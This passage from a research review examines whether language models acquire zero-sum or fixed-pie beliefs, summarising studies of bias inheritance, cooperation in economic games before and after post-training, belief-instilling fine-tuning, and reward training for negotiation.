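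Even then, human text may not be the source, because base models also differ in size and architecture. Researchers could test this directly, and check the last of the four predictions about inheritance, by training two otherwise identical models from scratch, one of them on more zero-sum writing. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, describe pretraining one model on different texts but reject it as costly and unrealistic. A cheaper substitute is to train an existing model further on invented documents, as Kumar and colleagues did. That shows whether text can shift a model, but not whether ordinary text gave it the tendency.

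### Thirty-two biases in two base models

Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, while T5's developers had used Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers trained each base model on each data set three times, for a total of 12 models. Each run used a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples.

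They tested for 32 biases by comparing pairs of prompts. To test anchoring, for example, they asked in one prompt what share of resources to allocate to a project, and in the other they first asked whether the share would be more than 74%. The difference between the answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a positive score means a bias in the direction expected of humans. The table shows averages over the three seeds for four of the biases.

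| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| In-group bias | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect, a change in answers when only the wording changes, clearly depends on the base model. By the formulas above, the base model's effect is about 0.38 and the fine-tuning data's is about 0.04. Loss aversion, weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, seems to depend on the data instead, with an effect of about 0.24 compared with 0.03 for the base model. The loss aversion result may be chance, though, because the assistant that OLMo's own developers trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.02.

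Across all 32 biases, the base model mattered more than the fine-tuning data. With each model's scores treated as a point in space, models with different base models were on average 12% further apart than models with the same one, while models with different fine-tuning data were only 4% further apart than models with the same data. The same pattern appeared in six assistants that other groups had made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

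A 12% difference is modest support for the claim that biases come mainly from pretraining. Chance also had a large effect on some scores. Three copies of OLMo trained on the same Tulu-2 data scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, so a single fine-tuned model is poor evidence of where a bias comes from.

The base models showed little bias on the three measures reported for them. One measure was how much a model judges invalid arguments by whether their conclusions are believable. On it, OLMo's score rose from 0.00 before fine-tuning to 0.53 after, and T5's rose from 0.03 to 0.39. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining creates a hidden bias and fine-tuning brings it out. But the base models may have failed to understand the questions. They scored 28.6% and 23.0% on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, where guessing would score about 25%. Under either explanation,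 a base model that gives no zero-sum answers could still become an assistant that does, partly because of its pretraining.

None of the 32 biases is a zero-sum belief or a fixed-pie assumption. In-group bias comes closest, but someone can favour their own group without thinking that other groups gain at its expense. The endowment effect, valuing something more because one owns it, could make a model refuse good swaps, but the cause would be overvaluing its own goods rather than misjudging the other side's interests. The fine-tuning also used only example answers, so it didn't test training by reward, which seems a more likely source of competitive habits.

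### Cooperation before and after post-training

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open models at three stages of training: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds together and could see up to 40 past rounds. The table shows how often they cooperated, averaged over four payoff settings.

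| Game | What a cooperative player does | Base | After examples | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | Pays so that two others gain more in total | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Shared resource | Takes less than it could | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Public goods | Pays into a shared fund | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Volunteer | Bears a cost that benefits everyone | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | Joins a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

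The post-trained versions cooperated less in all five games, but the pattern looks more like self-interest than a zero-sum belief that others' gains are one's own losses. Cooperation fell furthest in the donation game, where a player always earns more in the current round by giving nothing. In the assurance game, where joining is the better choice if enough others join, the post-trained models still cooperated more than three quarters of the time.

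Some of the base models' cooperation may also have come from a poor understanding of the payoffs. When the researchers raised the cost of contributing a point to the public fund from 0.2 to 0.6 points, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points in the base models and by about 10 in the post-trained ones. A model that chose at random would cooperate half the time at any cost. Random choice can't explain a rate of 87%, but cooperation may have fallen after post-training partly because the models understood the payoffs better.

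Post-training had the opposite effect in the traveller's dilemma. In this game, two players each name a sum, both receive the lower one, and whoever named it gets a bonus at the other's expense. Their combined payoff is highest when both name high sums. On average, the post-trained models named sums 62% to 67% of the way up the allowed range, compared with 40% for the base models. If post-training had made the models treat the other player's gain as their own loss, they should have named lower sums.

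Post-training made the models more sensitive to a long record of past play. When the researchers showed them 40 past rounds instead of two, average cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 points in models trained on examples, and 11 points in models trained on preferences or rewards. One possible reason is a feedback loop in which a model defects after its partner does, and neither readily starts cooperating again.

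When the researchers told post-trained models that a public goods round was the last, showing them the record of past play still lowered their contributions by an average of 12 to 16 points, even though withholding always earns a player more in a last round, whatever happened before. The effect varied widely between model families. Where it occurred, retaliation or distrust explains it better than a belief that the total is fixed.

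Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds. The base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games the post-trained model did better, by about four to one. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves predictions towards how people should behave and away from how they react to one another over time.

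If people bargain as though the pie were fixed, base models should therefore be the better place to look for that habit. But in the study's bargaining and negotiation games, players only divided a sum of money or agreed on a single price. They had no chance to benefit from trades across issues, so the result can't show whether base models have learned the fixed-pie assumption.

Comparisons of finished models are harder to interpret. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5% across 25 models in 38 games, while an index of competitiveness stayed between 0.28 and 0.38. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or generation. The paper suggests that pretraining gave the models similar strategic competence and that each company's later training made them more or less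 cooperative. This is plausible, but companies also choose their pretraining text, so only a comparison with the base models could separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

### Six beliefs and a late bus

A text can also pass on a belief without stating it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* tested this with three pairs of beliefs about oneself, drawn from the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy: worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable.

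The researchers had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who held a given belief. It wrote about 343 replies for each belief, using the same prompts each time, and at most 1.2% of them contained a word that named the belief. The researchers then fine-tuned ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on the replies for one belief at a time.

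The questionnaire used to measure the effect had 96 situations, each with six replies, one for each belief. Random choice would match the trained belief 16.7% of the time. After training, the models selected it 31% to 41% of the time, even on kinds of question that the training had not included, such as what the person would do next or why the event happened. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't reproduce this shift.

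The researchers also had three of the models play a trust game. The table shows the share sent and the share expected back after training on the negative belief, minus the same shares after training on the positive one, in percentage points. The Llama figures are averages of three training runs.

| Belief pair | Sent: Llama 3.1 8B | Sent: Qwen3 8B | Sent: Gemma 4 E4B | Expected: Llama 3.1 8B | Expected: Qwen3 8B | Expected: Gemma 4 E4B |
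|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | −3.1 | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.9 | −3.4 | −3.5 |
| Connection | −2.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | −3.9 | −1.6 | −3.7 |
| Competence | −1.4 | +0.2 | −2.0 | −2.3 | −1.3 | −1.7 |

Models trained on negative beliefs mostly sent less and expected less back, but only by a few points. The researchers had expected beliefs about connection to matter most, but beliefs about worth had the largest effect on the amount sent in four of the five training runs. They conclude that trust changed with how negative the training replies were overall, not with any one belief.

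The effect on bargaining was larger and went against the prediction. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable accepted unfavourable divisions 18 to 26 points less often than those trained on the reactions of someone who feels capable. A change in how a model bargains therefore does not reliably show what belief it has acquired.

All these effects came from training. In separate tests, the researchers skipped this training and instead put the belief in the prompt, as a one-sentence statement or a description of a persona, sometimes with example replies. The most effective prompt for each model shifted its questionnaire answers by 7 to 21 points. Prompts also reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. These tests didn't include the trust game, so the study doesn't show whether putting a belief in the prompt changes how much a model sends.

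The effects of training and prompting may also have different causes. When the researchers controlled for similarity between questionnaire replies and the text the model had just seen, the specific effect of a trained belief remained, but that of a persona description almost disappeared. The description may therefore have worked mainly by suggesting similar wording.

The study also gives some idea of how ordinary human text might pass on a belief. When the researchers presented the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam, 75% to 81% of the effect remained. So a model could absorb zero-sum beliefs from writing about what other people think, and people tend to portray others' thinking as more zero-sum than it is. But mixing in replies based on a different belief made the effect less specific than mixing in neutral replies did. Human writers disagree a great deal, so their combined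 text should instil any one belief less strongly than replies that all share one point of view.

### Training a zero-sum belief in or out

Researchers could adapt this method to zero-sum beliefs by writing pairs of reactions to the same events, one from someone who assumes that others gain at their expense and one from someone who doesn't. For example, on hearing that a colleague got a raise, the first person might think that there is less left for everyone else, while the second might think that the company has started paying better.

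The two sets would need to be equally cheerful, because the trust-game results depended on tone. Either set can include both happy and unhappy reactions, such as delight when a rival loses a client in the zero-sum set, or gloom about a flood that hurts the whole town in the other. The reactions should also leave out any wish to beat other people, or the training might instil a competitive aim instead of a zero-sum belief.

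The researchers would train copies of a model on each set of reactions and on neutral reactions, then test them on subjects that the reactions never mentioned. Good tests would be judging who gains from a purchase, estimating a negotiating partner's payoffs, and bargaining over the earlier two-issue example. A control task with a fixed total would show whether a model trained away from zero-sum thinking had started to see joint gains where there are none.

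To remove an existing zero-sum belief, developers could train the model on reactions that lack it, or try to cancel the belief inside the model. In three of the models in the first-person study, the researchers found a direction in which training on a belief had shifted the model's internal activity. Adding this direction to a model without that training reproduced at most 30% to 60% of the training effect. Subtracting a zero-sum direction might weaken the belief, but probably wouldn't erase it. When the researchers removed the belief-specific part of Llama's fine-tuning, the share of its same-tone choices that matched the trained belief fell only from 51% to 45%. No preference would give 33%.

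Any such test should also vary the role the model is told to play. When the researchers removed the instruction to act as a person talking to a counsellor, or replaced it with an ordinary assistant prompt, the effect of the first-person training shrank to 44–88% of its original size.

### Rewards for a good deal

Training by reward can teach a model to trade across issues without examples of how to do it. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Qwen 2.5 7B negotiated in six games with a fixed partner based on the same model. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected 400 conversations and trained the model to send the kinds of messages that led to higher rewards. The reward depended only on the trained model's own result and shrank by 10% with each extra turn.

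The average reward on new sets of values rose from 0.52 to 0.70 in the game with books, hats and balls, and from 0.25 to 0.35 in a job negotiation over five issues. In both games, the trained model began to trade across issues, made more use of its partner's stated preferences, and revealed its own values less often. Trading raised the model's own score, so it could learn to trade without giving any weight to its partner's score.

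Part of the increase came from reaching deals faster. A deal worth 1 point counts for 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, on the fifth turn but 0.81 on the third. Measured without this discount, rewards still rose in all six games, so the trained model also got better deals. The reward didn't include its partner's score, so these figures don't show how much joint gain the deals created.

The model didn't learn to trade in every game where trading was possible. In a game where two campers with different priorities divide food, water and firewood, it mainly learned to propose acceptable deals sooner, and models trained with some other methods earned higher rewards. The researchers tested the trained models on new cases of the same six games, but didn't report testing whether the training affected their performance on cooperative tasks, such as sharing information with a team.

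### Rewards for winning

In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, and was rewarded only for winning. The winner got +1 and the loser −1, or both got 0 for a draw, so the rewards always added up to zero. Even in the negotiation game, an exchange that helped both players would earn nothing extra unless it also helped one of them win.

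A model that learned to treat these games as zero-sum would be correct, but it might then wrongly treat real negotiations, where both sides can gain, the same way.

Other habits did carry over to new tasks. Qwen3 4B's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although its training included no such questions. Working through a problem case by case appeared in 72% of game records late in training and in 71% of mathematics answers. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the mathematics answers. Because some habits evidently spread further than others, we can't infer from these results whether treating a partner as an opponent would spread too.

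The researchers tested the models on new games, but the goal in these was also to win, and they left cooperative games to future work. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether this kind of training makes models less cooperative. Researchers could test this by running the information-sharing task from *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* before and after the training. In that study, clearer instructions or a small payment restored sharing in some models. If they did the same for a model that shared less after the training, the training would have changed its default behaviour without removing its ability to cooperate.

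### Fine-tuning for selfish or moral play

Researchers can also fine-tune a model directly on selfish or moral choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* used a formula to generate examples for two agents. The formula counted only the agent's own payoff for the "rational" agent, and added a moral concern with a weight of 0.5 for the "moral" agent.

In trust games, the moral agent invested at a rate of 0.99 and returned money at a rate of 0.88. In ultimatum games, both agents consistently proposed equal splits. A selfish player has a reason to offer half if it expects the other player to refuse anything less, and the rational agent's offers were consistent with its stated beliefs about the other player. The same offer can therefore come from different aims. Both agents also sometimes chose actions that weren't the best given their stated beliefs, so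 training a model to make different choices doesn't guarantee that its beliefs will change to match.

More cooperation isn't always an improvement. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which moral training encouraged cooperation but could also make models easier for selfish partners to exploit. A model that makes concessions without getting anything in return hasn't learned to find joint gains, as the sellers in the car negotiations showed.

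Cooperation learned in one setting also may not carry over to another. In the single-round public fund game in the CoopShift experiments, models trained on preferences or rewards contributed about 9 percentage points more often than those trained only on examples. In repeated play, they contributed about 1 point less often. In the volunteer game, they went from 3 points ahead in a single round to 7 points behind in repeated play, and the change went in the same direction in all seven model families. A researcher who tested only single rounds could have missed that the gain disappeared once the models began to react to one another.

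Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that large models are more likely to choose an option when it is labeled "Cooperate", and this could mislead researchers in a similar way. Fine-tuning could merely strengthen the label's effect and still appear to work in every new game that used the word. Tests of whether the training carries over therefore need new labels as well as new games.

### A new answer, a new skill or a new belief

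Suppose a model playing A in the two-issue example makes the fixed-pie assumption and guesses that B also values X at 8 and Y at 2. After fine-tuning, it rejects zero-sum statements on a questionnaire. Fine-tuning may have changed only its questionnaire answers, or it may have also changed its skill or its belief. The table shows how researchers could distinguish these possibilities.

| What changed | A's guess about B before the talks | A's deals without B's payoffs | A's deals with B's payoffs |
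|---|---|---|---|
| Only its answers | Still 8 and 2 | No better | No better |
| Its bargaining skill | Still 8 and 2 | Better if it learns B's values during the talks | Better, if it used to miss the trade |
| Its belief | No longer assumes 8 and 2 | Better, if it can find the trade | No better |

A changed belief can't explain an improvement in the last column, because A no longer has to guess. The earlier choice between 8–8 and 6–4 would show whether a competitive aim had also changed.

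The model in *Iterative Policy Optimization* could have improved without changing its beliefs. Asking what the partner wants and offering trades raises the reward even for a model that starts each negotiation by assuming opposed interests. To find out whether its beliefs changed, researchers would need its estimate of the partner's payoffs before the first message.

The first-person study held knowledge fixed while changing a belief. The researchers selected factual questions that both the "incapable" and "capable" versions of a model answered correctly. When they added "I don't know" as an option, the "incapable" version chose it about three to six times as often. A comparable test for a zero-sum belief would use two versions of a model that find the 16-point deal equally often when shown both sides' payoffs, but differ in how often they look for it when they aren't.
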